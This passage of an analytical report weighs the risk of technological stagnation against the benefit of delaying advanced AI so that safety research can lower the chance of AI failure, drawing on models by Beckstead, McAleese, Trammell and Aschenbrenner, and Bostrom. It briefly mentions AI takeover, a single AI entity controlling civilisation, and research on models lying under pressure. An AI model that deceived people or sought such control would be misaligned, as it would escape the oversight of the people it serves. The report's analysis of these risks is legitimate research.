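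His range averages over all the ways the century might go, including those in which better defences arrive, while the illustration assumes that humanity is already stuck with dangerous weapons. This difference in scope does not easily explain such a large gap between the two figures. Even if all of the 1% fell in the third of futures that tend towards stagnation, the hazard in those futures would be only about 0.04% a year. Reaching 0.1% requires assuming that stagnation begins at an unusually bad moment or that the danger rises after 2100.

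The total risk also depends on how long stagnation lasts. MacAskill points out that if it had a 90% chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length would be over a thousand years. Multiplying that length by the annual risk would overstate the total, because a civilisation can perish only once. In this example, an annual risk of 0.1% gives about a 26% chance of catastrophe. An annual risk of 0.003% gives about 3%, most of which comes from the ten-thousand-year case.

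### An estimate that favours speed

In 2015, Nick Beckstead published a model of the trade-off for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding which areas of science to support. People had told him that speeding up AI would be harmful because safety research was not ready. He wanted to compare that harm with the benefit of spending less time exposed to other risks.

Beckstead took his numbers from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which reported an informal poll at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. The median estimates were a 19% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would be the cause. Beckstead subtracted the second from the first, leaving 14 percentage points for all other causes, and spread them evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100. He assumed that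 AI, if it went well, would make the other risks negligible.

Each year of speed-up removes 14/85, or about 0.16 points, of other risk. The risk from AI is 5 points, so a relative increase of 3.29% in that risk would cancel the gain. The break-even increase is 16.47% for a five-year speed-up and 32.94% for a ten-year one.

Beckstead did not estimate how much the risk from AI would rise, because he could not think of a simple and reasonable way to model it. Instead, he gave an example in which 20 more years of safety research would cut AI risk from 5% to 2.5%. That is an average reduction of 0.125 percentage points a year, which is less than 0.16, so in this example speeding up would make humanity safer in the average year.

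Beckstead's example is much closer to break-even than it looks. If AI risk falls by a constant proportion each year and halves in 20 years, the first year removes 0.17 points, more than any later year. Allowing for the chance that AI fails also lowers the risk added by a year of waiting to slightly below 0.16 points. With his numbers, the formula gives an optimal delay of nearly three years. Beckstead warned that the picture becomes more complicated if the gains vary from year to year.

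The 5% is probably also too low for this comparison. Participants were estimating the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, which includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by then. If they thought there was a 50% chance that nobody would, the risk from AI once somebody built it would be 10%. Halving that risk over 20 years would remove an average of 0.25 percentage points a year, which is more than stagnation would add.

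For readers who disagreed with the survey, Beckstead calculated the break-even increase for other ratios of AI risk to all other risks.

| AI risk compared with all other risks | Rise in AI risk that cancels a one-year speed-up |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as large | 11.76% |
| Three-tenths as large | 3.92% |
| Equal | 1.18% |
| Three times as large | 0.39% |
| Ten times as large | 0.12% |

Someone who thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else should therefore oppose a one-year speed-up if it raises AI risk by even an eighth of one percent in relative terms. Beckstead concluded only that the net effect was unclear. He had little confidence in the conference estimates and guessed that the respondents were unusually worried about catastrophe. Sandberg and Bostrom also advised treating the results with caution, and noted that they had omitted blank answers, some of which might have meant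 zero probability.

### An estimate that favours delay

McAleese starts from Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, which put total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. McAleese counts state risks separately from the transition risks of new technologies. The yearly rates below spread Ord's figures evenly over the century.

| Risk | Ord's estimate per century | Average per year |
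|---|---|---|
| All natural risks, including asteroids | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |

The first four rows add up to McAleese's state risk of about 0.003% a year. Asteroids contribute almost nothing, at one in a million per century. McAleese treats the last three rows as transition risks. Their combined risk is about 8% per century, close to the 10% that Ord assigns to AI.

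He compares the risk from stagnation with the reduction in AI risk from alignment research, which he expects to be one percentage point per year from a starting risk of 50%. He chose 50% because it lay between Ord's 10%, which already assumes a serious effort to make AI safe, and the 90% or more that he thought possible without such an effort.

Readers of the paper disputed the assumption of steady progress. One reviewer said they would be very surprised if cutting the risk from 50% to 49% took as long as cutting it from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. The reviewer also complained that the paper hardly argued for this core assumption. McAleese conceded that he might have underestimated diminishing returns. He had also written that the average rate of progress would be linear even if actual progress was not. That is true of any average, and it doesn't help planners,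 who need to know what the next year of research will achieve.

The reviewer's objection does not justify rushing AI. Suppose research removes one percentage point of AI risk in the first year, about 2% of the total, and the same proportion of the remaining risk in each later year. With state risk at 0.003% a year, the optimal delay becomes nearly 290 years instead of 50, because so much AI risk remains after the first few decades. McAleese's answer on state risks would hold even if he had overestimated the first year's progress by a factor of several hundred, though other estimates of annual state risk, given later, differ widely.

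The same reviewer doubted that an aligned AI would reduce every other existential risk to zero. Beckstead also doubted that AI would eliminate the risk from nuclear weapons, which people might still use to devastating effect, but he thought it might do more against biological weapons. If AI removed every risk in the first four rows except nuclear war, λ would fall by about a third, to 0.002% a year.

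### Where the fiftyfold gap comes from

Beckstead's 0.165% a year is about 53 times McAleese's 0.0031%. Most of the difference comes from which risks they count. Adding Ord's other man-made risks to McAleese's state risks raises the total from 0.0031% to 0.091% a year. Beckstead's figure is less than twice that, and the rest of the gap comes from the greater pessimism of the people at the Oxford conference.

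Sandberg and Bostrom's survey can be used for a similar check, because it lists median estimates for separate causes of extinction: 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident. These add up to 7.5 percentage points, all from technologies that did not exist in 2008 or were still immature. The estimates for older dangers are 1% for nuclear war, 0.05% for the worst natural pandemic and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism. The 4% for all wars belongs partly to both groups, because it includes nuclear war and presumably also wars with weapons nobody has built yet.

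These medians overlap and do not add up to 19%, so the total cannot be divided precisely. But the risks that would clearly remain without new technology come to between 1.1 and 4.1 percentage points, depending on how much of the figure for war is included. Over Beckstead's 85 years, that is between 0.013% and 0.048% a year. The conference participants' estimate for existing dangers was 4 to 15 times as high as Ord's, but their estimate of total risk was only about twice as high.

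Survey participants also thought a nuclear war that killed at least a billion people was ten times as likely as one that caused extinction. λ includes only permanent catastrophes, so using the larger probability would overstate the nuclear part of λ by a factor of ten, unless many of those wars left a civilisation that could never recover.

The two calculations also differ in their starting risk from AI. Under the break-even rule, waiting is worthwhile if AI risk falls each year by a proportion greater than λ(1 − q)/q. With Beckstead's hazard and an AI risk of 5%, safety research has to cut that risk by about 3.1% a year. With McAleese's hazard and an AI risk of 50%, a cut of 0.003% a year is enough. The required cuts differ by a factor of about a thousand, of which the difference in λ contributes a factor of fifty and the difference in AI risk a factor of about twenty.

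### Whether future technologies belong in the stagnation hazard

Molecular nanotechnology accounts for 5.5 of Beckstead's 14 points, but a stagnant world would not invent it, so those points do not belong in λ. Including future inventions made sense for Beckstead's question, which was about the effect of speeding up AI while other science continued.

Even then, spreading their risk evenly over the century can mislead. In an example from Beckstead, AI would arrive in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing in 2060. Bringing AI forward to 2045 would not change the risk from the manufacturing, because AI would have come first anyway. If the manufacturing were due in 2047, the same five years would put AI first instead of second. A smooth yearly rate describes neither case. Working out whether faster progress across all technologies raises or lowers the total risk requires a model in which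 the hazard changes as technology advances.

Engineered pandemics are harder to classify because the tools for altering viruses already exist but are still improving. A stagnation that began in 2050 might leave the world with far more dangerous tools than one that began today. Adding Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics to the state risks gives a hazard of 0.037% a year, twelve times McAleese's figure.

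An average over a century could still understate the danger of stagnating at the wrong time. Beckstead expected the risk from a new technology to be small at first, then rise, and perhaps fall again as people learned to prevent or contain accidents and attacks. If all of Ord's one-in-thirty risk were concentrated in 30 bad years, the risk in those years would be about 0.11% a year. A world that stagnated during that period would stay at that level, which is close to the 0.1% in MacAskill's illustration. So 0.1% a year is a reasonable value for stagnation at the worst moment, but not for stagnation in general.

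The table applies each estimate to the example from the previous section, with an AI risk of 30% that falls by 10% a year.

| What counts towards λ | Risk per year | Risk per decade | Optimal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's chance that civilisation ends, excluding AI takeover | 0.0013–0.013% | 0.01–0.13% | 52–74 years |
| Ord's state risks, as McAleese uses them | 0.003% | 0.03% | 66 years |
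| Existing dangers in the 2008 survey | 0.013–0.048% | 0.13–0.48% | 40–52 years |
| Ord's state risks plus engineered pandemics | 0.037% | 0.37% | 42 years |
| All of Ord's risks except AI | 0.091% | 0.9% | 34 years |
| All risks except AI in the 2008 survey, as Beckstead uses them | 0.165% | 1.6% | 28 years |

For a stagnation that began soon, the middle rows seem the most defensible, which puts the added risk between 0.03% and 0.5% per decade. These figures are guesses by people who study catastrophes, and there is no record of past extinctions of civilisation to check them against. But λ would have to be about 27 times higher than even the last row for building AI immediately to be the best choice in this example. Anyone who argues for haste because of stagnation therefore has to show that AI is already fairly safe or that safety research is achieving very little.

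### What AI already in use does to the premise

MacAskill called stagnation a worry for people who expect advanced AI to take a long time. He thought growth would take off if software could do the work of researchers, because the number of people would no longer limit the supply of ideas. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he left open whether this would happen within the century of progress he believed remained. AI systems have since begun to do part of the work of research, especially programming, so it matters how much of it they must do to prevent stagnation.

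If today's AI systems made researchers 20% more productive and then stopped improving, technological growth would rise by a fifth at once, but ideas would keep getting harder to find. With β at 3 in the growth equation, the boost equals about six years of the growth in research effort that used to sustain technological progress at 1% a year. To replace that growth permanently, AI would have to add 3% to effective research effort every year.

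One or two years of productivity data, good or bad, would therefore neither confirm nor refute the stagnation argument. Output per worker can jump when companies automate routine tasks, even if the pace of discovery doesn't change. Better evidence would be total factor productivity rising for many years while the number of human researchers stayed flat.

AI systems already in use would normally keep running during a delay to superintelligence. They would still contribute to medicine, energy and defences against pandemics, so the delay would sacrifice only the additional progress that a more powerful system could bring. The more useful existing AI proves to be in research, the weaker the claim that only the next, riskier system can prevent stagnation. As existing AI sped up research, λ would shrink as a measure of stagnation, but the danger from new inventions would grow, since tools that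 speed up vaccine development may also speed up the engineering of pathogens.

MacAskill also mentioned ways to delay stagnation that do not depend on AI. Huge numbers of people could contribute to research but never get the chance because they are born into poverty. Many people also have fewer children than they want, and helping them have more would slow the fall in population. He thought increasing family size would be very hard, and new researchers take decades to raise and train. That is slow compared with most AI forecasts, but fast enough to matter if the slowdown is still most of a century away.

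## When faster technological progress lowers total risk

The estimates above express the background danger as a fixed yearly rate, but new weapons raise the real rate and new defences lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard change with technology, and their model is the most developed formal argument that stagnation is dangerous. In the abstract of their paper's latest version (December 2025), they point out that a growing body of work on growth and existential risk treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and humanity more likely to survive.

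### Crossing a dangerous range faster

In the simplest version, the hazard rate δ depends only on A, the overall level of technology. A given level may include both the ability to engineer a pathogen and the ability to detect it and make a vaccine, and δ(A) is the net danger. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X).

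As long as technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level once, so the hazard can be added up level by level instead of year by year. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time the world spends there. If Ȧ is the speed of progress, meaning the amount by which A rises per year, then

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Doubling the speed of progress through a dangerous range of technology halves the cumulative risk from that range. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, crossing the range in 100 years gives a cumulative risk of 0.1, or a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. Crossing it in 50 years gives 0.05, or 4.9%.

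This holds even if the next range is more dangerous. Suppose it carries a 0.3% annual risk of catastrophe and takes 50 years to cross at either pace. The faster world has an 18.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century, because it spends the second half of the century in the more dangerous range. The slower world's chance is only 9.5%, but that world still has the second range ahead of it. Over both ranges, its chance of catastrophe is 22.1%, compared with 18.1% for the faster world. People living through the faster century would think that progress had made them less safe. In this model, people who care about the distant future have a stronger reason to hurry than people who care about the short term. Trammell and Aschenbrenner remark in their January 2025 slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

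Speed affects long-term survival only if technology eventually becomes safe enough for the cumulative hazard, X, to be finite. Faster progress then lowers X. Otherwise, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed, so in neither case can faster progress raise the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

### Permanent stagnation and temporary delay

If technological progress stops for good, the hazard stays at its current level. As in Binder's model, a constant hazard above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

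Under permanent stagnation, catastrophe is eventually certain but could be a long way off. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after 693 years, and at McAleese's 0.003% a year, it takes about 23,000 years. A temporary delay is much less dangerous than permanent stagnation, and the break-even rule already accounts for the danger of a delay through λ. The eventual certainty of catastrophe is therefore not an additional reason to oppose a ten-year pause unless the pause is likely to become permanent.

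The result also assumes that the hazard cannot fall while technology stagnates. If treaties and better institutions cut a 0.1% hazard by 1% a year indefinitely, the hazard over endless stagnation would sum to only 0.1, which implies a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. But if the hazard stopped falling at any positive level, catastrophe would again be certain.

### How wealth could make the world safer

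So far, nothing guarantees that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a policy choice, x, which is the fraction of its potential output that a society consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for measures such as pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. The hazard becomes

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to policy. (This β is unrelated to the one in the growth equation above.) With policy held fixed, better technology always makes the world more dangerous, which concedes a great deal to pessimists.

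Policy changes as people get richer, because additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose from a catastrophe. At first the best policy is to spend nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later the best policy is to give up a growing share of output for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as a country grows richer.

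The curve leads to safety on two conditions. First, β must be larger than α, which means that a society could lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and putting all its gains into safety. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a parameter γ, which must be above 1. The paper cites several empirical studies in support of such values. If γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain even under the best policy, and faster growth can bring it forward by moving the world from a low hazard to a higher one.

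The prospect of faster growth also makes it optimal to spend more on safety today, because people have more reason to protect a richer future.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with a hazard of about 0.1% a year today, which peaks roughly 25 years from now. In the simulation, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden leap in technology equivalent to ten years of growth raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the leap skips only ten years of a dangerous period that lasts well over a century. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 173 years, and roughly two-thirds of the remaining risk comes more than a century from now.

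Growth that slows down can be as fatal in the long run as growth that stops. With the simulation's values, survival is possible only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. In the earlier example of an economy with a constant number of researchers, technology grows roughly with the cube root of time. That is far too slow, although the catastrophe might not happen for thousands of years.

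### When safety follows the calendar

The benefit of faster progress depends on safety policy keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it does not. The hazard is A multiplied by x, and x falls as (1 + t)^(−2) however fast technology, A, grows. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

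Some real safety measures probably depend on calendar time in this way. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty or train inspectors, and faster research does little to shorten that. The proof that speed lowers risk applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, so it does not cover a case where pathogen engineering speeds up but vaccines and regulation do not.

The authors also assume that governments choose the best policy by their own priorities, which may give little weight to the distant future. They acknowledge that Shulman and Thornley consider actual policy far from optimal, but reply that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that wealth would have bought. This condition is hard to meet for growth in general, but easier to meet for a single technology that could cause a catastrophe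 before policy catches up.

### Whether the time of perils will end

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad thinks there is poor support for the "time of perils hypothesis", the view that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. People who consider the present dangerous usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so their reasoning seems to predict more danger later.

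Some of them expect humanity to become wiser, but Thorstad finds that the arguments lack detail. He considers international unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for everyone, it would protect twenty times as many people, so its reason to reduce existential risk would grow at most twentyfold. Thorstad says this is orders of magnitude less than the hypothesis requires.

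Thorstad (2023) calculates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that existential risk would have to average less than two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving for a billion years. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the risk would take nearly 3,000 years to fall to that level.

Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects to the version that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. In that model consumption drives the risk, whereas technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, as Harris explains. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. The world will also probably spend too little on safety, because each country bears only part of the global risk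 and would rather let others pay to reduce it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that earlier writers mostly asserted the hypothesis without a strong defence, and they believe their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism. The model addresses his objection about consumption, because technology now raises the hazard directly. His doubt about safety technology remains, because the model assumes that β is larger than α, which would be false if safety measures created enough new dangers. His doubt about governments also remains, because the model still assumes the best policy.

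They also argue more generally that if the time of perils never ends, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so slowing down cannot secure a long future. This is right about whether humanity survives for ever, but people may also care how long it lasts. If technological progress stopped at a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, compared with about 100 if progress continued quickly to a permanent hazard of 1% a year.

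In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI might itself end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. The argument about stagnation relies on a similar possibility. Ending the time of perils this way would make the long decline in risk along the Kuznets curve unnecessary, but only if the transition to AI succeeded.

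### When discovery itself is dangerous

All of this treats danger as a state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include transition risk by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ measures how sharply faster progress raises the yearly hazard. If ζ is zero, speed does not affect the hazard and the risk is a pure state risk. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time exposed to it, so the total risk stays the same. This happens when each experiment carries its own fixed risk, as in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, because running an experiment sooner changes only when its risk is taken.

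Dividing the hazard by Ȧ again leaves Ȧ^(ζ−1) inside the integral, so in general faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. The table shows what happens if the world crosses the earlier range in 50 years instead of 100, with policy unchanged. The 100-year crossing carries a 9.5% chance of catastrophe.

| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Chance of catastrophe over the whole range |
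|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 6.8% |
| 1 | twice as high | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 13.2% |
| 2 | four times as high | 18.1% |

ζ could plausibly exceed 1 if rushing leaves researchers too little time to learn from one experiment before they start the next. Even then, faster progress can be safer, because the extra danger prompts policymakers to spend more on safety. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's β and γ. The authors warn that this result depends on a single safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Screening wastewater for new pathogens works that way, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

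If all risk came from new discoveries, stopping experiments completely would be safest. But the world also faces state risk, which builds up over time even if technology stands still. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the December 2025 version of the paper on this point. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, there may be a best speed, which is finite but above zero as long as any state risk exists. 2PM takes the paper to show that pausing technology merely lengthens exposure. But the same passage implies that the world may be moving faster than the best speed, in which case slowing down would reduce total risk.

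Suppose ζ is 2 and policy is fixed. If the state hazard is s and the transition hazard is cȦ², the risk per unit of progress is s/Ȧ + cȦ, which is lowest at the speed where the two hazards are equal. For example, if the state hazard is 0.04% a year and the transition hazard at today's speed is 1% a year, the best speed is one-fifth of today's. The same progress then takes five times as long, but the total risk falls by about 60%. Stopping would remove the transition hazard but leave the world exposed to the state hazard of 0.04% a year indefinitely.

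### What the result implies for AI

In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list three beliefs that together would justify faster AI development for someone who wanted only to minimise total risk:

- AI will soon speed up technology across the board, so that slowing AI slows everything.
- The hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than proportionally with the speed of progress.
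- Policymakers will strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

The belief about the hazard is hard to defend for the launch of a superintelligent system. The paper itself gives building an AI with unknown but immediate effects as an example of transition risk. If AI failure risk, q, were the same at every date, an earlier launch would add no AI risk and would shorten exposure to everything else. Launching early would then be right, as it is under the break-even rule when safety research achieves nothing. But if q falls with each year of preparation, an earlier launch raises it, and the proof that speed lowers risk no longer applies.

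A small rise in q, the risk of AI failure, would outweigh the survival gain in the simulation. The ten-year leap multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011, so if q is 30%, an increase to 30.8% cancels the whole gain. In this report's worked example, giving up ten years of safety research means launching AI with a 30% risk of failure instead of 10.5%.

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, suspects that the argument for speed fails if risk is low now and AI will raise it to a very high peak. A high peak alone does not refute the theorem, because a world that must cross it anyway still gains by crossing quickly. But it makes waiting more attractive to anyone who values the next few thousand years. Suppose the hazard today is 0.01% a year and crossing the peak carries a cumulative hazard of 0.5, which is a 39% chance of catastrophe.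 At today's rate, that much risk would take 5,000 years to accumulate. The commenter also suggests flattening the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

Some AI risk behaves like a state risk, including the hazard that Gan attributes to systems already in use. If better technology would bring reliable defences, reaching it sooner would shorten the exposure to this risk, and the argument for speed would apply to it. But if the defences require a more capable AI, developing that AI adds a transition risk, which has to be weighed against the exposure it would end.

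Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate AI deployment, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development. A government could delay the most dangerous systems while funding vaccines and allowing ordinary software to advance.

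## How much AI risk a year of delay removes

If a government delays only the most dangerous AI systems, the benefit is however much the extra time lowers the AI failure risk, q. The break-even rule compares that yearly fall with the stagnation hazard, and the fall is harder to estimate. Past nuclear crises and pandemics give some idea of how often the world comes close to disaster, but nobody has built a superintelligent system, so there is no record of how preparation changes the outcome. The published figures are judgements or modelling assumptions. Researchers have measured narrower things, such as how often a model lies under pressure and how much retraining reduces the lying.

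### What a delay can buy

Bostrom distinguishes two benefits of the safety work a delay allows. The work can make a system less likely to cause a catastrophe, and it can reveal how dangerous the system already is.

The second benefit is easy to overstate, because testing a system does not by itself make it safer. Suppose a planner's 30% estimate of the risk stands for two equally likely possibilities, a system with a 10% chance of failure and a system with a 50% chance. A perfect test would show which system the planner has, but the average risk across the two possible results would still be 30%. Testing helps if a bad result leads the planner to hold the system back until further research has brought the 50% down. Bostrom likewise says that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

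Stronger institutions can make developers willing to use safety techniques. A regulator with trained inspectors can stop a launch after a failed test, and an agreement between rival developers can let each of them use a safety method that slows its product down without falling behind the others. Without such institutions, a good safety technique might have little effect on q, because the leading developer might skip it.

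The value of a delay also depends on whether AI capabilities keep growing during it. If they do, the system launched at the end is stronger than the one available at the start, and may be harder to make safe. Suppose research cuts the risk from any given system by 10% a year, but each year's new system is 8% riskier than the previous year's would be with the same precautions. Then q falls by less than 3% a year.

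*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's views, argues that AI may speed up programming and capabilities research more than alignment or governance. The world would then be less prepared when it reached any given level of capability. With cars and guns, people had weaker versions first and learned from harms they could manage. A sudden jump in AI could remove that kind of warning.

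### Three possible curves

The table starts from an AI failure risk of 30% and shows how it falls under three assumptions. In the first, risk falls by one percentage point a year, which is McAleese's estimate. In the second, it falls each year by 10% of what remains, as in the worked example. In the third, it falls quickly at first and then more slowly, at the rates Bostrom assumes for the period after AGI exists: 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

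| Years of delay | Linear | Proportional | Fast, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 29% | 27% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 25% | 17.7% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| 20 | 10% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| 30 | 0% | 1.3% | 7.5% |

The linear path looks the most cautious at first but is the most optimistic after 30 years, because it assumes that the last percentage point of risk is as easy to remove as the first. McAleese's reviewer objected to the same assumption.

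The proportional path avoids this, but its 10% a year has no data behind it, since Binder chose the figure only as an illustration.

With a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year, the optimal delay is 30 years on the linear path, 33 on the proportional path and about 53 on the third. The chances of a good outcome after these delays are 97.0%, 95.9% and 90.4% respectively. The third path has the fastest start but the longest optimal delay because after ten years it still removes about 0.23 points of risk a year, more than twice what stagnation adds, and it continues to remove risk very slowly after that.

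The optimal delay would be shorter if the slow progress stopped altogether. Suppose research could never remove 10 of the 30 points, but halved what remained of the other 20 every year. The optimal delay would then be only about seven years, and humanity would launch AI at a risk of 10.1%. The length of the best delay therefore depends more on the slow later progress than on the early burst, and people know least about the later progress.

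If a planner can secure only one year of delay, that year raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.9 points on the linear path, 2.9 on the proportional path and 12.8 on the third. All three gains are far larger than the 0.07 points lost to stagnation in the first year, but a government might give up much more for 12.8 points than for 0.9.

### Bostrom's schedule

Bostrom argues that the rate of safety progress depends on whether the dangerous system exists yet. Before it does, in what he calls Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems, develop theory and look for techniques that seem likely to work at larger scale. He expects moderate progress in this phase, because not knowing the final system's algorithms and architecture limits what researchers can verify.

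Phase 2 begins when AGI is technically ready for deployment. Researchers can now run the real system in a restricted environment, study its behaviour and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" lasting weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress with help from advanced AI tools. Once the easier problems are solved, he expects progress to return to about its old pace for several years and then become very slow, with fundamental research and the design of new architectures still to do.

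He turns this into eight scenarios, which differ in how long Phase 1 lasts and in whether ordinary research removes 5% or 10% of the risk each year.

| Phase | Length | Fall in risk per year | k | Share of remaining risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% | 0.05 or 0.11 | 23% or 41% in five years |
| 2a: first study of the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 1.20 | 30% |
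| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 0.29 | 25% |
| 2c: return to the earlier pace | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 0.05 or 0.11 | 23% or 41% |
| 2d: fundamental research | indefinite | 2% | 0.02 | 18% in ten years |

The calculation in his Appendix E is an extension of the exponential formula. For each phase i, multiply the rate k_i by the time t_i spent in it, and add up the results. If AI would carry a risk of q0 today, its risk at launch is

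q = q0 × e^(−(k_1 × t_1 + k_2 × t_2 + …))

The first 1.3 years of Phase 2 remove about 48% of the risk that is left when AGI arrives. The five years of Phase 2c, at the 5% rate, remove less than half that share. The amount of risk a year of delay removes therefore depends greatly on when the year falls. If the initial risk is 30%, a year of Phase 1 at the 5% rate removes 1.5 percentage points, the first year of Phase 2 removes 12.9, and the first year of Phase 2d removes about 0.24.

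Bostrom chose these rates to make a qualitative argument concrete. The argument is plausible, since engineers usually learn a great deal from testing the actual machine. But experience with other machines does not show that the gain would be 70% a year or last 3.6 months.

Bostrom then calculates how long a pause after AGI arrives would be best for people now alive. The next table gives his results for the scenarios in which ordinary research removes 5% of the risk a year. The starting risk is the risk of launching AGI today, so in the lower rows the risk has already fallen before the pause begins.

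| When AGI arrives | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | no pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points where one phase ends and the next, slower one begins. A pause of 1.3 years therefore largely reflects the assumption that fast progress lasts 1.3 years, and is not an independent finding about how long safety work takes. If Phase 2b lasted three years instead of one, many of the best pauses would probably be longer too.

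Another reason the pauses are short is that Bostrom counts ordinary deaths during the wait and discounts later benefits. If a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year were the only reason not to wait, a starting risk of 30% would justify the 53-year delay calculated above, on the same schedule.

### Why he would hurry first and pause later

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can bring AGI forward as well as pause after it arrives. In most of these cases, the best launch date is earlier than the default. If the starting risk is 50% and ordinary research removes 5% a year, the best launch date is 1.3 years from today, whether AGI would otherwise have taken 5, 10 or 20 years. If ordinary research removes 10% a year, it is 4.1 years from today. He advises developing AGI quickly and then taking more time before launching it.

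This advice combines two claims. The much more secure one is that, when the total time is limited, some of it should go to studying the finished system. Suppose launch can be delayed by at most five years and q is 30% today. If it takes all five years to reach AGI, q falls by 5% a year, and launch follows immediately, the risk is 23.2%. Reaching AGI after 3.7 years and pausing for the remaining 1.3 gives a risk of 13.0%. The launch date is the same in both cases, so neither the stagnation hazard nor anyone's view about existing people affects the comparison.

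But this example doesn't show that getting to AGI even faster would help. If AGI arrived today and the world paused for the full five years, the risk would again be 13.0%, because Phases 1 and 2c both remove 5% a year. The gain comes from reserving 1.3 years for the pause, and a developer could do that by slowing down at the end without speeding up at the beginning.

The claim that humanity should shorten the total wait is less secure. If AGI is due in five years and the starting risk is 50%, keeping to that schedule and then pausing for 1.3 years lowers the risk to 20.2%. Hurrying to launch 1.3 years from today lowers it to 26.1%. Bostrom's calculation favours the hurried launch because people now alive would get the benefits five years sooner. On the impersonal view, the loss from five years of stagnation, at 0.1% a year, is only about 0.4 points, so accepting almost six more points of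 AI risk to avoid it would be a poor trade.

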